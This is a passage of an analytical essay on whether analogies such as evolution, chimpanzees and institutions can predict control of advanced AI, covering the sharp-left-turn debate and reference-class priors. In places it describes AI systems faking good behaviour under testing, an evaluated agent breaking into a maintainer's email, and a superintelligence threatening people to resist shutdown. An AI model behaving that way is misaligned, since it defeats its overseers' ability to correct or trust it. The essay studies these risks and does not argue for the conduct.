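| Genome | The model's numbers | The model's architecture, reward signal and training settings |
| Learning within one lifetime | What the model works out while it is running | Gradient descent |
| Adult desires | The aims the running model acts on | The aims the model has after training |
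| Moving from the savanna to the city | Using the model in new situations | Training a new model on different data |

The second mapping is closer to the biology, because a genome builds a brain that acquires an adult's desires through years of learning, rather than containing those desires itself. If the genome is like a training setup, then evolution shows how hard it is to determine what a learner will want by choosing only the setup. AI developers choose the setup too, but they can also decide what the model learns from and correct it as it learns.

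Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that ancient and modern humans are like two models trained separately on different data. People alive today learned from birth in a world with contraceptives, rather than growing up on the savanna and then moving to such a world. Two models trained on different data would be expected to behave differently, so people's use of contraception is a poor example of what worries developers most, that a single model might behave well in training and then differently in use.

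Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was not reassured. He objected that developers also keep training new systems on new data with new methods, and if a system's aims depend on those details, the aims could change every time. Pope found the complaint baffling, since a system's aims could hardly come from anything except its data and training conditions, and programmers choose both. He is right that they choose both, but Mowshowitz's worry remains to the extent that programmers can't predict which aims their choices will produce.

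### The sharp left turn

People draw two conclusions from the comparison. The first is that training gives systems aims nobody intended. The second is that a system's abilities will at some point leap ahead of whatever was keeping its aims in check, which Soares called the *sharp left turn* in 2022. Hunger and lust kept our ape ancestors eating and breeding in ways that served their fitness. Then human abilities grew enormously in a short time, and the same desires began to lead to behavior that did not. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* quotes Soares as writing that when a system's capabilities leap forward, "its alignment properties are revealed to be shallow". *Alignment* here means the match between a system's aims and the ones its developers intended. If so, an AI system could pass every test while it was weak and change just as it became too capable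 to correct.

Pope accepts that human abilities jumped but argues that the cause has no counterpart in AI training. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but what it learns is lost when the animal dies. Only genetic changes reach the next generation, and they accumulate very slowly. In humans, culture began to pass on some of what people learned.

He estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one small change to the species' genes. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Human abilities could take off while brains kept improving only gradually, because culture preserved learning that had previously been lost.

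AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the resulting model. They usually train the next model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power that reusing earlier work would help only a little. For example, if each model used four times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would use only a third as much as the newest.

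For an AI system to go through a sharp left turn for the same reasons as humans did, Pope says, a developer would have to

- deliberately create a learner inside the system, with a training signal of its own that makes no reference to human values
- give this inner learner billions of times more optimisation than the outer process that shapes it
- let the inner learner run without any supervision, limits or intervention.

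In the human case, the inner learner is the brain and the outer process is natural selection, which never intervenes when someone learns the wrong thing. Pope thinks this would be a terrible design even for a developer who cared only about capability. In experiments that put one learning process inside another, one method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner process, and later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of it.

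He compares evolution to an imaginary car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the "insane space clowns" who run it have used landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers may have to worry about fuel tank fires, but they can't learn much about them from EVO-Inc. Likewise, if we understand why human abilities jumped, and the reason doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI progress at all.

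Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, either because AI systems start doing AI research or because they collect their own training data. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the jump in human capabilities and easier to experiment on. For AI systems doing AI research, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in capability, and expects no serious conflict between any technique and any improvement. He considers AI systems collecting their own data riskier, because models get their values mostly from their data, so the values of a system that chooses its own data could drift.

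### Mowshowitz, Kulveit and Pope's answer

The funder Open Philanthropy held a contest on views about AI, and Pope's essay won first prize. Mowshowitz and Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, both wrote replies because of the prize.

Mowshowitz objected that the three conditions are too strict. A dangerous inner learner need not be deliberate, and it only has to be good enough to escape correction, even without a billionfold advantage. He also thought that Pope's own routes to fast progress resemble culture, since AI systems would be producing better training for other AI systems. Finally, he argued that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people had deliberately maximised their genetic fitness throughout, anyone would take that as good news about AI, so the actual history must be at least somewhat bad news.

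Pope answered that Mowshowitz had misread the conditions, which describe what it would take to repeat the human jump for the same reasons. AI could still go wrong in other ways. He also argued that the jump is no evidence of a general tendency for abilities to leap ahead. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Soares thinks the human jump would have been very unlikely without a general tendency, while Pope thinks culture made it almost certain either way.

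Suppose someone starts out 30% confident in the general tendency and believes that it would have made the human jump certain. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Confidence in the general tendency afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

The same history can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on a number that we can't get from the history itself. Pope considers Mowshowitz's alternative history close to impossible, which amounts to choosing the bottom row. Mowshowitz didn't accept that the jump was bound to happen, but he agreed that if it was, people should discuss the mechanism behind it and stop citing the event.

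Kulveit disputed the biology in Pope's account, which depends on earlier animals having had almost no way to pass on what they learned. Animals have several ways. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and Kulveit thinks this gives monkeys a great deal of capacity for imitation. Kulveit therefore asked why so much of the benefit of passing on learning had gone unused, if it was so valuable and animals already had ways to do it.

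Kulveit suggests that the important event was the start of culture itself, a second evolutionary process in which ideas compete and spread between brains. He imagines that reciting one exact string of 128 bits gives a human ancestor a 50% advantage in fitness. Our ancestors could have been able to pass the string on long before anyone stumbled on it, and everything would have changed once someone did. A history like that would make sudden jumps more plausible for AI as well. Kulveit argues only that nobody knows whether this happened, so the first half of Pope's "if" fails.

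One reader replied that these animal channels are far weaker than speech, and that imitation shows how to do something without explaining why it works. That seems right, and it supports a modified version of Pope's account in which earlier animals passed on a little and humans a lot. But it doesn't make the human jump certain, so the bottom row of the table looks too strong. A position between the middle and bottom rows is easier to defend, and it would make the human jump weak evidence for a general tendency.

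Kulveit also doubted that AI training leaves so little to gain from passing on knowledge. In 2023, if someone explained a new idea to GPT-4, the model kept none of it in a new chat. A system that could pass on everything its copies learned at work might improve quickly. But the gain would probably be much smaller than the one Pope attributes to culture, since models already keep what they learn in training.

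### Cannell, Soares and the size of the human population

The claim about unintended aims doesn't depend on a sudden jump, and its critics make different objections. Cannell denies that anything went wrong between evolution and humans. He rates humans as more than 10,000 times as successful in evolutionary terms as a typical great ape species. That ratio is plausible if success is measured by population, since there are about eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He thinks Soares focuses on one detail, the condom, and ignores the overall result. Some people also seem to pursue something like fitness on purpose, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines. If other drives failed, genes that make people want descendants would become more common.

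Cannell adds that if intelligent species regularly lost interest in reproducing, we should find traces of some that died out, such as the ruins of a dinosaur civilisation. But the absence of ruins mostly shows that technological species are rare. Humans are the only one we know of, and although we have succeeded so far, we could still fail. Cannell notes that forerunners of the condom are at least 5,000 years old, but the contraceptive pill has been on sale only since 1960.

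A commenter on his post objected that selection doesn't favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and the two can come apart. Take a gene whose carriers always have slightly more offspring than other animals, but which makes life worse for everyone as it spreads. If *p* is the share of animals that carry it, let the average number of surviving offspring per animal be

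carriers: 1.1 − 0.2*p*

others: 1.0 − 0.2*p*

Carriers always leave 0.1 more offspring on average than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until every animal has it. Each animal then leaves only 0.9 offspring on average, and the population falls by nine-tenths in about 22 generations. The gene is completely successful by the standard of selection, even though it drives the species to extinction.

Cannell replied that humans do well on any reasonable measure, so the choice of measure doesn't affect his argument. Humans have done well so far when measured by population. But the example shows that how a species fares, what selection favours and what its members want are three different things.

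Soares is concerned with what people want, and he separately defends the claim that they aren't trying to maximise their fitness. Most people would refuse to have their enjoyment of beautiful scenery replaced with a mechanism that served their fitness more efficiently, and their reasons would have nothing to do with how many descendants they expected to have. Parents would also go on loving their children if the children somehow swapped their bodies for silicon and no longer had genomes. He is surely right, and Cannell's population figures don't contradict him.

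The two differ more over what follows for AI. People do care about having children, so an optimist could say that selection got fairly close and that developers might get close enough too. Soares answers that small mismatches grow as an agent gains more ways of getting what it wants. When sex nearly always led to children, wanting sex was almost as good for fitness as wanting children, but contraception lets people have sex without having children.

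Birth rates so far give some support to each view. One commenter on Cannell's post put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, just above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and many rich countries are well below that. Another commenter expects groups that want more children to make up a growing share of the population. If so, selection would be slowly correcting the mismatch, but developers would need to correct a capable AI system much faster.

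### Whether there was a target to miss

Another objection is that selection had no goal that humans could have failed to adopt. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 post, says that "evolution is not a person, and it does not have goals". Fitness measures which traits spread, and those traits vary, so selection may favour thick fur in one century and resistance to a disease in the next. By contrast, a developer who trains a model to classify pictures rewards the same thing throughout. Some critics argue that if the comparison holds at all, it suggests that AI systems should be more likely than humans to want what their training rewarded.

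That last step assumes that training rewards what the developers want, but much of it rewards what they can measure, such as ratings of a chatbot's answers. Evolution's lack of a goal doesn't by itself separate it from training, since gradient descent doesn't have goals either. The people who run gradient descent do, but what a process selects for can differ from what its products want even if nobody had a goal for the process. Soares himself agrees that evolution can't want things.

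The post's more important argument uses the second mapping. A genome would have to make adults care about an abstract idea, however they grew up, using only instructions for building a body and brain. It is hard to see how DNA could encode the concept of a gene, let alone the wish to spread one. Evolution's failure to do this is very weak evidence that developers will fail to control a model's aims, because developers adjust the trained network directly. It would be stronger evidence if developers tried to control those aims by choosing only the model's architecture and training settings, which nobody proposes.

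The post also points out that selection favours the spread of inherited traits, and not, as is often assumed, the copying of a molecule. If it favoured copying, animals would fill their cells with spare DNA, which would take very few resources. The post argues that most people are therefore partly aligned with evolution, because they want there to be future people much like themselves. Soares would reply that such people don't care about the genes themselves. The disagreement is about how closely what people want has to match what evolution selects for, and biology doesn't settle it.

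### The argument over the book

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, criticised the book soon after it appeared. He thinks evolution is useful for showing newcomers that a trained system doesn't automatically adopt the goals its trainers intended, but a poor guide to how hard the problem is. No one was guiding evolution to make creatures that would still pursue fitness in new surroundings, whereas developers can try to make a system's aims hold up in new situations. They can watch a model in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and shape it in detail during training. They can also partly inspect its internals and train against a desire for power, which natural selection often rewarded. MacAskill doesn't conclude that AI is safe, and has put the risk of a catastrophe at between 1% and 10%.

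One defender of the book replied that the critic had attacked an argument it doesn't make. On this reading, evolution supports only the claim that the relationship between a system's training and its aims is complicated. Yudkowsky and Soares then add that some unintended aims are hard to spot and remove, and that others may appear only after a system has reflected on its goals or built a successor. Another reader doubted that many people would take the book this way. The longer version is a better argument, but it depends mostly on the added claims. Humans inventing contraception gives little reason to believe those claims, so the evidence for them has to come from AI systems.

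In a separate reply, Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but he expects those tools to fail if companies race to build superintelligence. He imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the general may behave differently once he is strong enough to succeed, and no earlier test quite reproduces that situation.

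Paul Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding. If people had been breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks the result would probably have stayed friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and cleverest humans kept running the programme with care, it might not fail until humans were far more capable than they are now. Breeding is closer to AI development than natural selection is because, as with the dog breeders, someone is choosing with an aim. But the comparison shares the weakness Bensinger describes, because nobody can observe how an animal would behave if it were in charge.

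Two objections in *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's September 2025 review of the book, affect the comparison, although she doesn't discuss evolution itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems will have alien values because developers grow them rather than designing them. Collier points out that developers train the leading models on human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. Natural selection had no comparable source material. She adds that when these models have behaved badly, the reasons have been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter people, for example, because flattery keeps people using the product. So a model's unintended aims may be more familiar than the book suggests, although familiar aims can be dangerous too, as human history shows.

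She also argues that the book relies on a sudden jump in capability without defending it. The book claims that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test", but she says that if progress is gradual, developers will have more than one shot, and work on current models will help with later ones. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, agrees that details matter but calls the review disappointing. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump, and Bensinger's story of the general shows how it could work without one. Still, Collier is right that gradual progress should lower confidence in disaster, because it leaves more time to study systems that are almost as capable as the first dangerous one.

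### What a single case can support

Some of these disagreements are about what happened to humans, and others are about how closely AI development resembles that history. More fossils or birth records wouldn't settle the second kind.

| Disagreement | About | What could help settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did human abilities jump because culture preserved learning that had been going to waste? | Biology | Archaeology and studies of how animals learn from each other |
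| Will people's wish for children keep the species going? | Biology | Birth rates over several generations |
| Does the genome correspond to a model or to a training setup? | Mapping | Working out which parts of each process determine the resulting aims |
| Does AI development still waste learning on a large scale? | Mapping | Measuring what systems gain when they can keep what they learn |
| Can developers find and correct unintended aims? | Mapping | Testing AI systems, including for aims they might hide |

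Defenders and critics of the comparison agree that selecting for success at something doesn't necessarily produce agents that want it. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* says the comparison was originally meant to show this. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this weak claim but rejects anything much stronger. A single case is enough to prove the weak claim, so a developer can't infer that a model wants to be helpful just because it was rewarded for being helpful.

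As with humans and chimpanzees, one case can't show how often such mismatches occur. The rate is one in one if the reference class is species able to understand what selection favours, since humans are the only member, but it may be tiny if the class is all animals with brains. Kulveit thinks selection has kept the brains of every other species mostly in line with fitness, but even there the count depends on what qualifies as a mismatch. In the 1980s, biologists in Western Australia saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, apparently because the shiny, bumpy glass looked like a very large female. Anyone calculating a rate would first have to decide whether this is the same kind of mismatch as contraception or just a mistake about what a bottle is. The rate would still come from creatures that nobody had tested and retrained as they evolved.

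## Which features make a comparison informative

We can't say whether a beetle courting a beer bottle is the same kind of mismatch as contraception until we say what the two would have to share. Every comparison with AI raises the same question, and counting similarities and differences isn't enough to answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Sameness of colour among swans follows the same logical rules as sameness of length among line segments. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

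Greater similarity between two cases can even weaken the inference from one to the other. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is the better candidate. The same could be true of AI. An agent with lasting memories and a career to protect would be more like an employee, but it would also have more reason to resist replacement.

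### Stating the link

Paul Bartha's test has two conditions. In the source case, the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected to the outcome someone wants to predict. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target case, and no known difference that would prevent it.

The encyclopedia illustrates this with geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube should have the largest volume. Bartha's method is to write out a proof for rectangles and see what it relies on. A rectangle with sides *a* and *b* has an area of *a* × *b*. Rectangles with the same perimeter also have the same *a* + *b*, and two positive numbers with a given sum have their largest product when they are equal. A box with edges *a*, *b* and *c* has faces with areas *ab*,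 *bc* and *ca*. Boxes with the same surface area have the same sum of these three areas, and their product is

*ab* × *bc* × *ca* = (*abc*)²

which is the square of the volume. The fact about products also holds for three numbers, so the volume is largest when the three faces are equal, and the box is then a cube.

Hinton's premise about intelligence and control doesn't explain how one leads to the other. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opposing views of AI risk, records six chains of argument from four speakers that offer an explanation, which is that a much more intelligent being can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones. That describes a hunter quite well, but the people who cleared the chimpanzees' forests barely needed to understand chimpanzees. They needed tools for taking the land, and the chimpanzees couldn't stop them. If intelligence leads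 to control in this second way, a gap in intelligence endangers people only to the extent that it lets an AI system get hold of things they depend on.

In the comparison with institutions, an employer can control a more capable agent because the employer has a test that good work passes more often than bad work, and can withhold pay. This fails if the agent can tamper with the test. Anyone who offers hospital managers as evidence about AI therefore has to argue that the AI system would be unable to tamper with the test.

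An analogy that passes Bartha's test shows that its conclusion is worth investigating, but not how probable it is. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in laboratories. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he suspected that they would attract lightning too. He wrote "Let the experiment be made" without estimating the odds.

### Comparing the stages most likely to differ

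The philosopher Daniel Steel developed a test for a common problem in medicine, where researchers know how something works in animals but not whether it works the same way in people. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce on food. They cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins also had more liver cancer, but as Khosrowi (2019) notes in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, many people in the same populations had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically test the effect by giving people aflatoxins, so they had to work out whether people were more like rats or mice.

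Showing that rats are a good guide to people seems to require already knowing how aflatoxins act in people, which would make the rats unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. His solution, *comparative process tracing*, is to learn the chain of causes in the animal and then compare the species only at the stages where they are likely to differ. The best stage to compare is a late one that every effect has to pass through, because any earlier difference that matters will show up there.

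Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* quotes Steel's account of the research. The first phase of metabolism was similar in mice, rats and people, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very efficiently, while rats and people did not. In rats, the product then bound to DNA and caused a particular kind of mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. Rats were therefore a better guide than mice to the poison's effect on people.

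The comparison with chimpanzees also involves a chain of causes: one party becomes more capable, finds a use for something the other needs, and takes it, and the other can't get it back. People's position probably differs most from the chimpanzees' at the third step, because people start out with the computers, the electricity and the passwords. Researchers can test whether AI agents get past limits on their access without first settling how intelligent the agents are or what their goals are. According to Christiano, the agent in the UK evaluation broke into a maintainer's email, so people's advantage at this step may be smaller than it looks.

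Pope did something similar when he compared how evolution and AI training pass on what has been learned. Kulveit, replying in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, in effect objects that nobody knows the chain of causes on the evolutionary side well enough to make the comparison.

*Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) describes Steel's method as the best analysis of such inferences so far, and as a more detailed form of reasoning by analogy. But Russo (2009) points out in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. This is a serious problem for AI. A system that accepts correction because it shares its developers' aims would look the same at that stage as one that does so because it has recognised a test.

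Khosrowi also argues that predicting the effect of something new is harder than explaining something that has already happened. Researchers studying aflatoxins were explaining, since people had already eaten the poison and some already had cancer. But suppose free bed nets reduce malaria in one region, and a charity wants to know whether they would do so in another. People there might hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing. If nobody in the region has ever had a free net, statistics from the region can't show which they would do.

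Predictions about controlling much more capable AI are of this second kind. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the chain separately, for example by checking whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes. Researchers can also ask people how they would use the nets, but people may give whatever answer gets them the nets. AI developers can likewise test individual stages on current models and ask a model what it would do with more freedom, although a capable model may be able to predict which answer they want.

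### How alike the old cases are

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a simpler condition in an online argument about the outside view. He wrote that the outside view works well when a forecaster has a dozen past cases and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other. His example was predicting how long Christmas shopping will take. He thought forecasts 20 years ahead might have a hundred possible reference classes, and that choosing one would amount to assuming the conclusion.

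Yudkowsky's opponent gave examples of long-range forecasts that would have worked. In the 1890s people feared running out of coal, and in the 1960s they feared running out of food, but the economy kept growing at about 2% to 3% a year. These examples arguably meet Yudkowsky's condition, since one 20-year stretch of a modern economy is a lot like another. Yudkowsky answered with nuclear weapons, powered flight and the Moon landing, for which the record showed only that nothing similar had happened before.

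The condition is useful because it applies to the whole class rather than to one pair of cases. But using it requires measuring how different two cases are, and the result depends on which features we choose to compare.

### Analogies that pass for models

Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at the institute Epoch AI, argued in 2024 that most analogies for AI risk are misleading. He accepted that they can help explain an idea, but argued that they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave, while giving the impression that the speaker has a credible model. For instance, calling AI an alien species suggests a lot about its motives, but calling it a guide dog would suggest opposite ones.

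An analogy is different from a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones, who holds that people should judge an analogy by how similar its two sides are and a model by how well it makes sense of the data. The billiard-ball picture of a gas became a model when physicists could use it to calculate, for example, that halving a gas's volume at a constant temperature doubles its pressure. Nobody can use the history of chimpanzees to calculate how often next year's AI agents will break their limits.

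*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a related point about wars. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, so that is a reasonable first estimate for the next war. But it would be absurd to rely on that figure for a war already under way, because even poor evidence about the war itself is much better. The post accepts that in 2005 broad comparisons were a reasonable part of a guess about AI, but argues that evidence from trained systems has since superseded them. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist promises empirical evidence and then brings up human evolution. The optimist says she had expected "empirical evidence about AI, not the same analogy to an unrelated field".

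This criticism is right about existing systems. But the dispute is about systems more capable than any that people have tested, so results from current models may not apply to them. Those results are still a much better guide than the history of apes.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has defended analogies, arguing that people can't think or communicate without them. Even someone who hears that AI runs on computer chips will think of other things that run on chips, which will help in some ways and mislead in others. Any two things are similar in some respect, so a speaker should say which. For example, it is fine for hobbyists to invent new programming languages but not new viruses, and someone can argue that AI is like viruses in this respect. That claim is much narrower than saying that AI is like a pathogen, and a critic can check it.

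In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes applies the same standard to evolution. He accepts it as proof that certain things can happen when a process produces a learner. He doesn't think it can be used to predict whether a particular training method will produce a particular behaviour, because "learning algorithms" is too broad a category. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly points out that evolution is only one example of a more general argument, that you can't tell from a system's good scores how it gets them.

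Barnett's criticism therefore works best when someone makes a comparison without saying what the similarity is. If they do state the similarity, the disagreement is about whether it affects the outcome.

### The features on which the sides part

One such feature is whether the weaker party made the stronger one. A maker chooses what a system learns from, where it runs and what it can access. Byrnes explores how much this would change the comparison with evolution by imagining a designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them hunger, pain and a taste for sugar, tests them in Africa and leaves. Although she had a goal and tested her design, she is surprised when she returns in 2025 to find ice cream, video games, and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

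But Ev was away for 100,000 years. If she had visited every decade and adjusted people's brains, she might have caught many of the changes early. Being able to inspect, test, copy and retrain the stronger party therefore seems to matter more than having made it. Unlike an employer with an employee, developers can retrain a model without understanding the numbers inside it, run copies of it through thousands of situations and go back to an earlier version.

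A comparison is also more informative if the weaker party tried to control the stronger one. Chimpanzees never tried to control humans, so we have no failed attempts from which to learn how hard it would have been.

How much an overseer has to prevent depends partly on where the stronger party's aims come from. LeCun expects AI to lack humans' drive for dominance. *The Selfish Machine* notes that others call this false reassurance, and Hinton's argument about sub-goals supports them. Still, a system that readily accepts correction would be much easier to oversee than one that resists it.

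People also disagree about the size and kind of the capability gap. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) quotes a writer who considers a computer built around a star to use all its energy. People can work out the limits on how much such a machine could compute, and they know that signals between two of them could not travel faster than light. Chimpanzees can't reason about human science and politics in anything like this way. That is a real difference between the chimpanzee-human gap and the human-AI gap, but oversight requires more than knowing what is physically possible. Someone who knows a computer's physical limits may still be unable to find a back door in its code. Overseers most need to be able to check the work, which they can sometimes do even if they could never have produced it, as with a mathematical proof.

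Allies can make up for what the weaker party lacks. A hospital manager doesn't have to understand surgery if she can call on surgeons who gain nothing by protecting each other.

People can learn by trial and error only if they notice failures and can reverse them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses four points at which people might stop a dangerous superintelligence: while it still depends on them for resources, before they build a fully automated economy, before they give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and when they try to shut it down. The paper argues that noticing the threat and turning the system off is far too simple a plan, because a superintelligence might arrange for something harmful to happen if anyone tried, or convincingly threaten to. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a system that greatly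 exceeds people in virtually every domain. Shutting down and starting again may well work for less capable systems, so whether people can recover from failures depends partly on how much more capable the system is than they are.

The last two features are about the evidence rather than the two parties: how many independent cases there are, and whether people chose those cases because of how they ended.

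### The comparisons side by side

The table applies these features to the main comparisons and to Hinton's exception, the infant. The weaker party comes first in each heading, and the last column describes people and AI as of 2026.

| Feature | Chimpanzees and humans | Parasites and hosts | Institutions and experts | Evolution and humans | Infants and mothers | People and AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
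| Weaker party made the stronger | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can inspect, test, copy and retrain it | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Tried to control it | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Has equally able allies | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Notices failures and can reverse them | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Source of the stronger party's aims | Natural selection, culture | Natural selection | Natural selection, upbringing, pay | Natural selection, culture | Natural selection that favoured care | Training on human writing and ratings |
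| Capability gap | Wide | Very wide | Narrow, by subject | No clear measure | Wide, but closes | Uneven, may widen |
| Independent cases | One | At least 20 | Very many | One | Few | None yet |
| People chose cases for their outcome | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | – |

Several entries are open to dispute. Evolution gets a "yes" for making humans, but someone who thinks a maker must have a purpose would put "no". It gets a "partly" for retraining because the genome is treated as a training setup, which selection changes without ever correcting a brain as it learns. Someone who compares the genome to the model itself could defend a "yes", because selection then looks much more like retraining.

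Parasites don't try to do anything in the ordinary sense, but they get a "partly" because they have adaptations for steering their hosts, which chimpanzees never had for steering humans. They get a "partly" for retraining because the jewel wasp acts directly on a cockroach's brain but can't practise on a copy.

Medical schools train surgeons for years, but students arrive with their own aims, so institutions only partly make their experts. The "yes" for reversing failures describes an ordinary employer, who can dismiss people and go to court, but the sultans of Egypt couldn't reverse what the Mamluks did. An infant can cry again if nobody comes, and other relatives can step in, but it can't undo being abandoned for good.

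The entries for AI will probably cause the most argument. People can call on human experts and on other AI systems, but the experts may fall behind and the systems may not act in people's interests. Developers catch some failures and retrain the model, but nobody knows how many they miss. A pessimist might accept every "yes" in this column today but expect several to become "no" as systems improve.

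No source case matches AI on every feature. In the first five rows, evolution matches AI in two, institutions and infants in one each, and chimpanzees and parasites in none. None of these five cases has AI's "yes" for inspecting, testing, copying and retraining, which is one reason optimists give this feature so much weight.

The same rows can be used for a rough version of Yudkowsky's test. If "yes" counts as 2, "partly" as 1 and "no" as 0, the distance between two columns is the sum of their differences. AI is 8 points from chimpanzees, 6 from parasites and from infants, and 4 from institutions and from evolution, an average of 5.6. The ten pairs of source cases are 4.8 points apart on average. AI therefore narrowly fails the test, though changing one or two entries could make it pass.

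But it comes so close only because the source cases are so unlike each other. Chimpanzees and institutions are 8 points apart, and a forecaster would need a very good reason to pool them. Chimpanzees and parasites are only 2 points apart, but AI is far from both. Yudkowsky's condition is therefore useful only when the source cases resemble each other, because otherwise adding more and more dissimilar cases would make any new one look ordinary.

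### One event, however many species

Humans have gained power over chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans, wolves and thousands of other species. Nearly all of them lost control to humans for the same reasons, so their outcomes are far from independent and are not separate cases of the less intelligent party losing control.

Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* cases have outcomes with a correlation of *ρ* between every pair, they are worth as much as this number of independent cases:

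*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

A thousand species with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent cases, and with a correlation of 0.9, about as much as 1.1. Adding more species barely changes this. The rise of humans is one event, so its thousands of effects are good evidence of how large it was but little evidence of how often such events happen.

Pessimists who cite both chimpanzees and evolution don't have two independent cases, because both comparisons draw on the rise of humans. This limits how far they can rely on the advice in logic textbooks that several analogies with the same conclusion support it better than one. They can still use the rise of humans to make two different points, one about who wins a conflict and one about where aims come from.

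Parasites are better in this respect, because the manipulation of hosts evolved at least 20 separate times. But biologists count only the parasites that succeeded, and nobody knows how many other lineages might have benefited from manipulating a host but never evolved a way to do it. Millions of infants are born, but they aren't independent cases, because human infants and mothers all inherited their relationship from the same mammal ancestors. Institutions offer by far the most cases, although many companies and governments copied their rules from each other.

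### If AI systems did most of the overseeing

People can't read everything that AI systems produce, so they may hand much of the checking to other AI systems. The capability gap between each system and its immediate overseer could then be small, even if both were far more capable than people. The size of the gap would matter less there than between people and the AI overseers.

Equally able allies would become the most important feature, and whether the overseers really were allies would depend on where their aims came from. Copies of one model probably share blind spots, so the formula for correlated cases applies here too. A hundred copies of an overseer whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent overseers. A few systems with different training could therefore be a better check than many copies.

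People would still need a way to notice failures without relying entirely on the overseers' reports, such as checking a random sample of the work themselves. They would also need to keep the ability to retrain or shut down the overseers. The fact that people made the first systems would matter less if later systems designed their own successors.

Handing the checking over to AI could also change the institutions that make it safe. Trott retells an example from Steel's book, in which an irrigation project let farmers in a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, nearly everyone was better off. But landowners then had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring their neighbours. Poorer villagers lost wages, and the landowners no longer had a reason to keep workers loyal with feasts and bonuses. Someone who had studied the village before the project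 could have understood it perfectly and still mispredicted the result. Similarly, if AI does the checking for ten years, an institution that controls its experts well today may train far fewer people who can judge their work.

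## What the reference classes yield when they are counted

Most arguments about controlling AI use one striking case or a handful, and few people have tried to count a whole class. Zach Freitas-Groff counted several classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. He wanted a *prior*, a starting estimate to adjust in light of other evidence, for how likely superhuman AGI is to cause human extinction and how likely it is to take control of resources that people would otherwise have.

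His priors for extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. His priors for the share of resources under AI control run from 5% to 60%, with averages between about 16% and 26%. He calls the work rough, but he published his inputs, so readers can see which choices raise or lower the estimates.

### What he counted

The table gives his figures for the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives. The first five rows are about extinction and the last four about resources.

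| Class | What he counted | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that died out | 0% | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
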